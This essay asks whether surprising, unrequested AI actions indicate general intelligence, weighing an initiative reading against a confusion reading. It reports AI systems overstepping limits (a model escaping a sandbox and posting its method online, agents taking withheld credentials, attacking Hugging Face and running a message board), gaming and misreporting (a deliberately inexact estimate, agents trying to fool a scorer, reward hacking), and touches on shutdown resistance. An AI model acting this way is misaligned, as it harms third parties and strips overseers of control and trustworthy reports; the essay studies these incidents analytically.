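# Surprising, Unrequested AI Behaviour as a Sign of General Intelligence

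## What counts as surprising, unrequested behaviour, and what an AGI marker is

Unrequested behaviour is an action by an artificial intelligence (AI) system that its instructions neither asked for nor clearly implied. It may be helpful, harmless or harmful. When such an action also surprises people, some see it as a sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. They usually think the system understood its situation and chose a useful step that nobody had asked for (the initiative reading). Others think the system misread its situation or instructions, or reproduced a pattern from training that did not fit (the confusion reading). A third group accepts that some systems show initiative but doubts that initiative is good evidence of general intelligence.

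The question is common in 2026 because companies now sell AI agents, which are models that use tools to take actions over many steps as well as answer questions. An agent with access to files, email and the web has far more ways to overstep than a chatbot has. In a column for the Indian newspaper Mint, Mala Bhargava wondered whether AI now has a mind of its own, after OpenAI's research agents found ways to leave one another messages without permission. She also cites the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which has recorded more than 1,600 reported incidents this year of AI systems ignoring instructions, getting past safeguards, inventing consent or acting against users' intentions. The number of reports can rise simply because more people use agents or the press takes an interest, and it leaves out unrequested acts that users welcomed. OpenAI's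 chief executive predicts in *Our principles*, a statement of the company's aims, that the emergent behaviours of AI will become harder to foresee as the technology advances (Altman, 2026).

### Surprise and the reading of instructions

An action can be surprising without being unrequested, and vice versa. Three of the four examples below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company judged too capable at hacking for general release.

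| | Instructions asked for it or clearly implied it | Instructions did neither |
|---|---|---|
| **The observer expected it** | A language model summarises the documents a user gave it | The final version of Mythos Preview takes a reckless shortcut on a low-stakes task, a habit Anthropic's staff already know about |
| **The observer did not expect it** | An earlier version gets out of a closed test environment and emails a researcher, as a simulated user had told it to; the email still catches the researcher unawares | The same version also publishes details of its escape on public websites |

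An action is surprising when a named observer gave it a low probability beforehand, so surprise depends on the observer's expectations as well as on the system. External testers had found an early version of Mythos Preview highly capable of getting out of test environments with known weaknesses, although it failed against a properly configured and updated one. Someone who had read those results would have been less surprised by the email. The word "emergent" also depends on expectations. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), connects it with capabilities that the developer did not explicitly anticipate. Surprise also fades without any change in the system. Once a company has documented a habit, the next instance of it moves up a row in the table.

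Whether an act was unrequested depends on how one reads the instructions. A user who asks an agent to tidy a downloads folder clearly implies that it may create subfolders and move files into them. Deleting old installers is arguable, and emptying the folder is well outside the request. In a real case described by Anthropic, a researcher asked an earlier version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation, and the model shut down all similar evaluations that anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. The researcher had asked for a shutdown, so only its extent was unrequested.

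Unrequested acts also differ in how they relate to the task. Many are *extra steps* toward completing it. In several cases, earlier versions of Mythos Preview, while working on an assigned task, obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. An agent also takes an extra step when it repairs a second fault because it blocks the repair of the first, and most users would welcome this.

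In other cases the system pursues a *replaced task*. One earlier version came upon the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method. It didn't report this, but worked out its own answer, reasoning explicitly that the one it submitted should not be too accurate. It had replaced the task of estimating with the task of producing something that would pass for an honest estimate. Reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture, often falls into this category.

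The remaining acts have *no visible purpose*, meaning that observers can't connect them to the assigned task or to any other goal. Such an act may still have a purpose, and if researchers find it by studying the model's reasoning or internal activity, the act moves to another category.

### The Mythos Preview posting

The best-known incident of 2026 mixes requested and unrequested acts, so people often retell it wrongly. In a test that Anthropic disclosed in April, a simulated user told an earlier version of Mythos Preview to try to escape a sandbox (a secured computer environment with restricted network access) and find a way to message the researcher running the evaluation. The researchers wanted to double-check the sandbox's security, according to *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* in the newsletter Understanding AI. The model got out, reached the wider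 internet and emailed the researcher, Sam Bowman, who was eating a sandwich in a park. Without being asked, it also posted details of its method on several hard-to-find but public websites. It did not gain access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or to Anthropic's internal systems.

*Incident 1613* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, counts only the posting as an incident. It explicitly excludes the escape, which the model had been instructed to attempt, and the email, which the simulated user had requested. Press accounts have been less precise. The opening lines of one news report listed in the database say that a model escaped and went online "without authorisation", but omit the instruction to try.

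The model's broad internet access is harder to classify as requested or unrequested. The sandbox should have allowed contact with only a few predetermined services. Anthropic counts gaining broader access among the "additional, more concerning actions" that followed the escape, whereas the database's editors treat getting past the network restrictions as part of what the simulated user asked for. The editors' reading seems better, since the model needed some way to reach the researcher, but narrower access might have been enough.

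It is also unclear what kind of unrequested act the posting was. Anthropic calls it an effort to demonstrate success. The user wanted to know whether escape was possible, so if Anthropic is right, the posting was a clumsy extra step that gave more proof than anyone needed. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a commentary on the system card, says that nobody entirely knows why the model did it. Anthropic is "fairly confident" that the severe incidents as a group were, at least loosely, attempts to complete the user's task by unwanted means, not to pursue an unrelated hidden goal. This somewhat supports its account of the posting but does not settle it.

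### How a model becomes an agent

Developers build a system like Mythos Preview in stages. During pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of documents. Training software compares each prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the network's weights. After a vast number of adjustments, the network can continue almost any kind of writing, including program code, legal letters, forum arguments and stories about rebellious robots. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

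Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant or agent. Developers typically train it on examples of good answers, then let it attempt tasks and reinforce whatever scores well. Anthropic says it aimed at this stage for an assistant whose behaviour fits its constitution, a published description of how its models should behave. Because a score only approximates what developers want, training can also reinforce reward hacking, where the model scores well without doing what they intended. Anthropic noticed reward hacking that loosely resembled the later incidents while monitoring Mythos Preview's training, but could not tell how it would carry over to real use.

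To run a model as an agent, a developer wraps it in a program called a harness or scaffold, which gives the model instructions and a list of tools. The model writes text, often beginning with a chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before acting or answering. When the text contains a command for a tool, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This loop can repeat hundreds of times without a person checking the steps. According to Understanding AI, coding agents such as Claude Code run on the user's own computer, where they can often open files and install software. In a few incidents, Claude Code has deleted all of a user's files.

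An unrequested act may therefore come from pretraining, post-training, the instructions, or the permissions that the harness grants. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the parts and testers may be unable to separate them. They concede that the intelligence testers credit to a model then varies with its harness, which is awkward because a person does not become more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

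### Capability and propensity

A system's propensities are what it tends to do, as distinct from its capabilities, which are what it can do. Burnell and colleagues consider propensities, such as willingness to take risks, important for safety, but leave them out of their measure of progress toward AGI, which covers ten cognitive faculties. A single unrequested act shows that a system can do something, at least with those tools and in that setting, but it takes many runs to find out how strongly the system tends to do it. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in its internal use of Mythos Preview, and its automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts.

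The two can also move in opposite directions. On assessments that isolate propensity, every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used looked less risky than Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Yet Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. It compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. So a more alarming incident doesn't prove that a model has a stronger tendency to overstep. In the Mythos Preview case, people were impressed by the escape, which the simulated user had requested. The unrequested part was publishing a few notes on a website, which takes very little skill.

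### Where autonomy sits in definitions of AGI

Whether an unrequested act can count toward AGI depends partly on how AGI is defined. In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The idea that AGI involves some independence is older than OpenAI. An early book on AGI, which Burnell and colleagues quote, required a reasonable degree of "autonomous self-control". *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) goes further and reserves its top level of autonomy, at which it counts a system as an AGI, for agents that act independently on intrinsic motivation. Under a definition like that, real initiative would be part of what qualifies a system as an AGI.

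Morris and colleagues rate a system's capability by performance (how well it does a task compared with skilled adults) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well), and they grade its autonomy on a separate scale, from "No AI" to "AI as an Agent". Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers and users decide whether to use them, so a company could build an AGI and never let it act alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) also separates capability from autonomy and describes how a developer could vary an agent's autonomy without changing its model or tools.

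Morris and colleagues also list knowing when to ask for help among the abilities that generality requires. By that standard, if an agent takes withheld credentials when it could have asked the user, that is some evidence against its generality.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI without reference to autonomy, as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests for this with ten equally weighted abilities drawn from a standard theory of human cognition. The tests cover planning, as part of reasoning, but not acting unasked. The nearest item is remembering a user's preferences and applying them without a reminder. A system that never took a step beyond its instructions could therefore, in principle, score 100%. The paper treats "Self-Sustaining AI", which could run indefinitely, acquire resources and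 defend its existence, as a separate type that may arrive before or after AGI.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, scored these definitions on whether they state that autonomous goal-setting is required, excluded or a matter of degree. Morris and colleagues received the top mark, while the OpenAI charter and Hendrycks and colleagues received a partial one. These are one author's scores, and the charter's looks harsh given that its definition begins with the words "highly autonomous", though that phrase is ambiguous. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, treats autonomy as the ability to operate without human intervention or guidance, which is different from setting goals. An agent that works alone for a day on exactly the job it was given is highly autonomous in this sense, but it may set no goals of its own. An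 unrequested act bears on OpenAI's definition mainly if "highly autonomous" includes choosing what to do, and even then the system must also outperform people at most paid work.

### Markers and likelihood ratios

A marker is an observation that people use as evidence that AGI is near or has arrived. Its strength depends on its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a simple form when one expresses the probabilities as odds:

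odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

This formula does not include surprise. An observer may have thought the Mythos Preview posting very improbable and still learn nothing about AGI from it, if a system close to AGI and a system far from it were equally unlikely to post. The evidence depends on how those two probabilities compare, and comparing them requires a fixed definition of AGI. Someone who counts self-chosen goals as part of AGI and someone who follows Hendrycks and colleagues could agree on every detail of an incident, including its cause, and still give it different likelihood ratios.

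## The case that acting beyond instructions is a sign of general intelligence

People who treat unrequested behaviour as a sign of AGI believe that a system far from general intelligence would seldom show it. Some make the older and better-known argument from originality: a machine that only carries out orders originates nothing, so one that does something nobody ordered must be doing more. Others make the stronger argument from planning: a useful step that nobody asked for requires several abilities at once, which the person who wrote the instructions did not supply.

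### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

Lovelace's objection was about whether people had supplied the procedure, and it allowed for results they had not foreseen. She pointed out that the engine could solve a problem nobody had worked out, if someone knew the series of operations. She even imagined making up arbitrary mathematical laws and setting the engine to work on them. This would produce numbers that people might not otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she doubted they would be of much practical use.

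Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, answered Lovelace in 1950. He accepted that the machines she knew of gave her no reason to think a machine could originate anything, but he did not think this settled the matter for all machines. Some people held that a machine can never do anything really new, and Turing asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work was not simply the growth of a seed planted by teaching. He also rejected the claim that a machine can never take people by surprise, writing, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency."

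Turing admitted that machines surprised him largely because he calculated in a hurried and slipshod way. He might assume that the voltage at one point in a circuit matched the voltage at another, forget that he had assumed it, and then be astonished by the result of the experiment. He thought that people who deny machines can surprise anyone make a similar mistake about minds, by assuming that whoever learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Nobody does, so working out the consequences is valuable.

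But if surprise comes from the limits of the observer, very simple machines can cause it. Elsewhere in the same paper, Turing described a program he had written for a computer in Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, it returned another, and he defied anyone to study its outputs and predict the next. Nobody would call that program intelligent. Turing's reply is a good answer to the claim that machines can never surprise people, but it gives no reason to think that a surprising machine has a mind.

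Turing came closer to a positive account when he discussed machines that learn. He suggested that intelligent behaviour presumably departs from the completely disciplined behaviour of ordinary computation, but only slightly, and without becoming random or pointlessly repetitive. This better describes what impresses people about AI agents today, which is that an agent can go beyond its instructions and still act sensibly.

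### The two Lovelace tests

In Turing's own test, a computer passes if people cannot tell it from a human in conversation. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), objected that this encourages programmers to build tricks. They proposed a test based on Lovelace's idea of originality instead. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, sets out its conditions. An artificial agent passes if and only if:

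- it produces some output;
- it does so through a process it can repeat, and not through a chance hardware fault;
- its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

Whether the last condition identifies intelligence depends on what counts as an explanation. Riedl reports the criticism that no system could pass, because anyone able to build it could also explain its output, given enough time. Even for a system that learns, the designer could work out what data it must have learned from. Under this criticism, a fairly general explanation would count, such as "training on many stories adjusted the network until it could write this one".

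Suppose instead that explaining an output requires the designer to trace the calculations behind it. Nobody can fully do this for most outputs of a large neural network, so nearly all outputs would pass, including wrong sums and dull paragraphs. A weak network would meet the condition about as often as a strong one, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. The condition made more sense in 2001, when designers were less often unable to explain a program's output.

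Selmer Bringsjord, the philosopher and computer scientist who led the 2001 paper, considered this problem in a Mind Matters interview, *Thinking Machines?* (2020). He accepted that neural networks are black boxes whose developers don't know how they produce their results, but he denied that any had passed the paper's test. In his view, people understand the tasks themselves, such as playing Go or keeping a car in its lane, and know that they are mathematically simple, even when they can't follow how a network learned to do them. He gave the same answer to admirers of a famously surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo. He said a "novel that's of the right sort" would get his attention, once he had checked that the machine had not stored passages from existing books.

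This reply is sensible, but it changes the test. Bringsjord now requires the machine to do something for which nobody has an algorithm, and the designer's ignorance no longer matters much. It also doesn't matter whether anyone requested the result, so a novel he had ordered would presumably impress him just as much.

Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 test relies on requests. A human evaluator chooses a type of artefact, such as a story, and sets constraints on it. In Riedl's example, the story must include a boy who loves a girl, aliens who abduct him, and a talking cat that helps the girl save the world. The agent passes if the evaluator is satisfied that the result is a story and meets every constraint. The story need not be better than one an unskilled person could write, and a human referee can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person.

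To compare agents, each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another after each success until the agent fails. The agent's score is the average number of constraints at which it first fails. If three evaluators see an agent first fail at 4, 6 and 11 constraints, it scores 7. Riedl sets no score at which an agent counts as intelligent.

Riedl's test handles surprise well because a sceptical evaluator chooses constraints that the agent will probably fail to meet, and so commits to a low expectation before seeing the result. But the test measures only how flexibly a system can follow unusual instructions. This is probably good evidence of generality, but it doesn't cover acts that go beyond the instructions.

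Another proposed marker did depend on machines acting unprompted. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, a blog post about two early cases of AI systems getting round limits, recalls a view popular among philosophers around 2004 that if a computer said it was conscious, and nobody had deliberately programmed it to, it was probably telling the truth. Language models without corporate filters later said so constantly, and people put it down to imitation. A model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing can produce many things that no programmer chose, so the lack of an instruction is little evidence of where an idea came from.

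### What a useful unrequested step requires

The argument from planning starts from the work involved in taking a useful unrequested step, and does not depend on anyone being surprised or baffled. Suppose a user asks an agent to send out the month's invoices, and one client has recently moved.

To do anything useful about this, the agent needs a model of the situation. It has to know that an invoice is a request for payment, so sending one to an empty office achieves nothing, even though the instruction was only to send it. It also has to notice the email from three weeks ago in which the client announced the move, though nobody has marked it as relevant to invoices. Then it must find a good way to confirm the new address, perhaps by checking the client's website, and reject worse ones, such as writing to everyone who works there. Finally, it has to correct the address, send the invoice,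 tell the user about the change and go back to the remaining invoices.

Combining these different abilities in a situation that nobody prepared the agent for is close to what people mean by general intelligence. A person who writes a detailed request also does much of the thinking, by describing the problem, pointing out the obstacle and often suggesting a solution, so even a fairly weak system may succeed. A system that takes a step nobody requested hasn't had this help. If that is right, initiative should separate strong systems from weak ones better than following instructions does.

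The argument also suggests examining an incident by asking who did each part of the work. A case in Astral Codex Ten shows how much this can change how an incident looks. The Japanese startup Sakana built an "AI scientist" to run computer experiments and write papers about them. When the system could not finish within its time limit, it removed the limit, and people online said it had gone rogue.

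Jimmy Koppel, who looked into the case in depth, was unimpressed. The coding tool worked by showing a language model an error and asking for a fix, and here the error was that time had run out. The model needed hardly any initiative, since the tool had already identified the obstacle and the model supplied the most obvious fix. Sakana's programmers had also made no effort to stop the system from changing its own code.

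### Why almost any goal leads to the same subgoals

Whatever its task, an agent can usually do better with more information, access, money or computing power, so it has a reason to acquire them even if nobody mentioned them. Acquiring them is an instrumental subgoal, meaning a goal that a system adopts because it helps with some other goal.

A simple calculation shows why they are so common. Let *p* be the system's chance of success with the means it already has, and *q* its chance if it acquires something extra. Let *c* be the cost of acquiring it, on the same scale, including whatever weight the system gives to staying within its instructions. A system that picks the best option on these terms will acquire the extra means whenever

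*q* − *c* > *p*

The condition applies whatever the goal is. Suppose using some extra access carries a penalty equivalent to 20 percentage points. An agent with a 60% chance of success should leave the access alone if it would raise that chance only to 70%. If the task is impossible as set, however, *p* is zero, and even a 30% chance by another route is worth the same penalty. An agent that gives no weight to its instructions will take almost any route it can find. The stronger incentive to try another route is probably a large part of why impossible tasks appear in several of the best-known incidents.

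Omohundro (2008) gave the classic statement of the general idea in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies they will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Goal-seeking systems, for example, will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves. He wanted to warn that a system with a harmless goal may still do harm. A system can't reach its goal if someone switches it off, which is why researchers are interested in models that resist shutdown.

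Omohundro argues that a sufficiently advanced system will pursue certain subgoals because they follow from almost any goal. People who treat this behaviour as a sign of general intelligence must infer the intelligence from the behaviour, which works only if systems short of AGI rarely pursue such subgoals. His argument makes this harder to believe, because if the subgoals follow from almost any goal, modest systems should pursue them too once they can work out how. For example, a simple program that has to reach the exit of a maze will fetch a key if the exit is locked. Nobody takes this for general intelligence, because the programmer put the key and the door among the few things the program can consider.

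The range of options matters just as much in more capable systems. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical blog post from Utrecht University, illustrates Omohundro's argument with a computer that aims to win at chess and so threatens anything that stands in its way. Ordinary chess programs, however strong, never behave like this because they choose only among chess moves and have no option to act on people or power supplies. So an instrumental subgoal is much better evidence of generality when nobody listed the options in advance and the system had to find one in an open-ended setting.

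### OpenAI's o1

In 2024, OpenAI recognised an instrumental subgoal in one of its own models, o1, which it had trained to reason at length. The company tested o1 on hacking tasks before releasing it. In one task, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, testers asked the model to break into a protected file and report its contents. They had set up the test wrongly, so the file was out of reach, but the model got it through a part of the test system that it should not have been able to use.

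OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from models. It added that the example reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same subgoals. According to the blog post, the behaviour is less remarkable because the testers had told a hacking model to hack, had not told it to leave their own system alone, and had configured that system so poorly that getting in was easy.

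These descriptions are compatible, since an engineer who logs in to restart a server that is down also acquires access as a means to an end, without alarming anyone. The o1 model did much more of the work itself than Sakana's system did. It had to find its own way to the file, without a tool passing it an error to fix. But o1 was clearly a long way from AGI. In the same evaluation, it could solve some high-school-level hacking challenges but none at college level. A system can therefore carry out every step of the planning argument in a small and forgiving setting while still being weak at that kind of task. A more convincing case would need a harder problem and a longer plan.

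### The Hugging Face incident

The best recent example is from July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation on a cybersecurity evaluation found a way to communicate. About 700 of them went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

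Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, later listed what she had been wrong about. Her list shows how the findings differed from what a well-informed observer had expected, although she wrote it only after learning the facts. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had started several helpers. She had also read that agents were leaving each other notes, and suspected that reporters had garbled something more ordinary. Instead, she found over 70,000 messages and files from less than a week on the main message board alone.

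The agents also divided up the work. METR found that one acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of them on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents developed conventions for claiming ownership of shared tools and for vetoing one another's actions, though some of the arrangements broke down into conflict. Even so, METR believes the agents reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long time.

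Cotra was also struck by how readily agents made sacrifices for others. Some ran experiments that could ruin their chances on their own task because the results would be useful to the group. Other agents pressured them to do this, in what she calls a very human way. METR's details make the sacrifices look smaller. Recruiters often looked for agents with little budget left, and one reminded an agent that it had no score to lose because it had supposedly disqualified itself already. Still, Cotra says that agents often helped their peers when doing so didn't particularly benefit their own task.

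The obvious reply, which early reports made, is that the agents were only pursuing the score OpenAI had assigned them. Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent became "hyperfocused" on maximising its score, and adds that the agent was after the answer sheet. Kervin's *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem* (2026) stresses that nobody had told the models not to do it.

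METR's findings support part of this reply. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, as the calculation about subgoals would predict. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This differs from Semafor's report that they were mainly after the answers, but their aim still came from the evaluation, and no new ultimate goal appeared.

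The reply explains the agents' means less well. OpenAI assigned the tasks but did not ask for a message board, a coordinator or an attack on another company, and the initiative reading is about steps like these. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would be broadly useful and were inclined to help their peers. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it.

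The reply also does not easily explain why agents would put their own score at risk, since an agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to do that for a stranger. The agents may have treated the group's success as their own, or they may have reproduced patterns of teamwork from human writing. The second possibility would fit the confusion reading better than the initiative reading. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

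The agents were also badly wrong about their situation. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they spent days on ways to deceive it. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so most of this impressive effort was unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had answers that would have passed, but they did not submit them. Their belief about the check came from reading a paper about the benchmark, so a careful person might have made the same mistake.

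The incident is much stronger evidence for the planning argument than o1. The setting was open-ended, the work lasted for days, and the agents improvised much of their own organisation. They also came close to what Bringsjord described as a "MacGyver" kind of creativity, in which a machine takes something that people made for one purpose and does something completely different with it. He had never seen this when he spoke to Mind Matters, and he ranked it above ordinary problem-solving but below true originality. A message board that the agents improvised inside a company's systems seems to qualify.

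However, the agents worked in a narrow field, using cybersecurity tools on cybersecurity tasks, and most of their improvised projects also involved getting round software. Their coordination is better evidence of general ability, because it would be useful in almost any field. Cotra's conclusion was about danger. Compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, the incident felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She did not present it as a sign of AGI, and she described the change mainly as one in propensities, such as how ambitious, cooperative and deceptive the agents were.

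### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

Two months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did say that AGI had arrived, but for other reasons. When the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, he ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

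Some outlets turned this into a statement by the company. According to the summary at the top of Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*, OpenAI says Astra marks the arrival of AGI. NDTV is more careful and notes that OpenAI's official documentation contains no formal declaration that AGI has arrived.

Brockman's reasons concerned capability. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that he saw computer use, by which he meant a model's ability to work with a screen, forms and web pages much as a person does, often faster, as a possible start of the AGI era. He also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once predicted. In the company's demonstrations, Astra formatted a contract, built a 3D game, searched for food and booked a tennis court. These tasks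 are varied, but they are the kinds of thing a user would ask for.

The dispute over the claim has also been about how well the model does what people ask. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness and 66% with the standard one. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers and benchmark creators attribute the record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says in a footnote that its harness changes two settings to better match real-world use, and that neither change specifically targets the benchmark. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, says that Astra effectively reached human parity.

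OpenAI advertises Astra as a model that oversteps less. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, did so 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. On a set of computer tasks that OpenAI chose because they encourage misbehaviour, the failure rate fell from 22% to 2.4%. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, told reporters that the company had taken particular care to teach Astra to stay within what the user intended.

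The true rate of such unrequested action may be higher than these results suggest. Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raises the concern that it behaves well in order to pass. Either way, OpenAI clearly regards this kind of action as a fault to remove and does not offer it as evidence of AGI.

The comparison with Sol counts against using unrequested acts as a measure of progress. Sol took part in the July incident, although an unreleased internal model played the main role. Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so the model that did far worse in unfamiliar situations also overstepped far more often. Training probably explains this. In terms of the earlier calculation, OpenAI seems to have raised *c*, the penalty that the model attaches to leaving its instructions, while its ability to find other routes continued to grow.

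A defender of the initiative reading can answer that Astra still takes unrequested steps, but better ones. OpenAI says that the model fills in routine gaps from context, asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, and keeps working on other things while it waits. If the user does not reply, it makes sensible assumptions but holds off on consequential decisions. This is closer to how a good employee works than what the agents did in July, and it probably takes more understanding. It is also much harder to notice, because when an agent fills in a gap correctly, the user tends to feel that the instruction had implied it.

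The launch announcement describes an OpenAI test of whether models could turn software flaws from the previous three months into working attacks. During the test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had known about, and this turned out to be useful.

Whether the discovery was unrequested depends on what the task allowed. If the instructions confined the model to the known flaws, it replaced the task with an easier or more promising one, much as the July agents tried to do. If they asked only for a working attack, it found an unexpected way to do what it was told. In either case, the discovery is good evidence of skill in cybersecurity. OpenAI then made the discovery useful by deciding to report both flaws to the software's maintainers.

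## The case that such behaviour is confusion carried over from training

Supporters of the confusion reading think that agents often take sensible steps nobody asked for without having worked them out, contrary to what the argument from planning assumes. Such a step may come from something the model picked up in training, or from the program that runs the model, and people then read a purpose into it. If so, systems far from AGI should take such steps about as often as systems close to it, and the likelihood ratio should be close to 1.

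Supporters have several mechanisms in mind. An agent may run in a simple loop that tries to fix whatever error appears. A faulty reward may leave a habit behind. When post-training has not covered a situation, a model may also fall back on the text it learned to predict in pretraining, which includes a great many stories about AI. (Unclear instructions can mislead a model too, even one that is otherwise working well.)

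### Deep Blue's strange move

People were reading deep purposes into machine errors long before language models existed. In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played six games against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and won the first. Near the end of that game, Deep Blue was clearly losing and was calculating how to hold out as long as possible. Then, as its co-designer Murray Campbell explained on UALR Public Radio (2014), it switched at the last second to a completely different move. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* attributes the switch to a glitch that stopped the computer from selecting one of its candidate moves and led it to play at random.

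The statistician Nate Silver has argued that Kasparov took the move for a sign of superior intelligence and lost confidence. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston, who retells the argument, notes that Kasparov never beat the machine again. Deep Blue won two of the remaining games and drew three.

A designer described the bug, so it is well attested, but its effect on Kasparov is much less certain. Boyd thinks nobody will ever fully understand it, and The Conversation treats the idea that the bug decided the match as speculation. Accounts disagree about which move caused the stir. Klint Finley wrote in Wired in 2012 that it came at the end of the first game or the start of the second, depending on who tells the story. He also quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who admired how Deep Blue defended "while ahead". Deep Blue was losing when the bug struck, so Seirawan must have had another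 move in mind. The popular version probably merges a random move in one game with a good move in the next.

Experts can also make the opposite mistake and take a brilliant move for an error. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised the people who built or studied them. In one, David Silver of DeepMind recalls the move that made AlphaGo famous in 2016. It broke the conventions of Go so badly that players thought the operator might have made an error, but it helped to win the game. Kasparov may have mistaken a random move for a brilliant one, and in both cases the surprise alone was not enough to tell which kind of move it was.

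### A loop that fixes whatever error appears

Researchers know enough about the program surrounding Sakana's AI Scientist to say what probably happened. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that the system tried to extend its time limit instead of making its experiments run faster, which is milder than the usual claim that it removed the limit. Dharna and colleagues pass on the developers' later account, in which the limit went from two hours to four.

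Jimmy Koppel's explanation, which Astral Codex Ten accepts, is that the model was only supplying the obvious fix for a time-out error. This would not require it to want more resources, or to see the limit as a rule that somebody had set for a reason. The developers' own description supports Koppel. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 383*, a newsletter about AI research, quotes them as saying that they returned errors to the tool after any "failure or time-out". Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the system independently and found that the tool would retry up to five times, often cycling through flawed versions of the same code, as one would expect from a loop with little understanding behind it.

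Koppel's explanation does not account for everything the system did. In one run it wrote code that relaunched itself, and the copies multiplied until a person stepped in. In another it saved its progress after every update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Neither edit was a response to an error message. The storage case suggests ordinary clumsiness, and because the same system made both edits, the self-copying may have been clumsiness too, even though it sounds like the start of a takeover.

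One unexpected benefit of the loop that the developers list is that every successful run caught and fixed an error. People who had heard only about this might have praised the system's diligence, because whether the loop seems rogue or conscientious depends largely on which error it receives.

The system has improved since then. Sakana AI has announced that a paper describing the system appeared in Nature in 2026, and that one of the papers the system generated passed peer review. These results are evidence about its research ability, but the 2024 edit required almost none.

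### Habits left by faulty rewards

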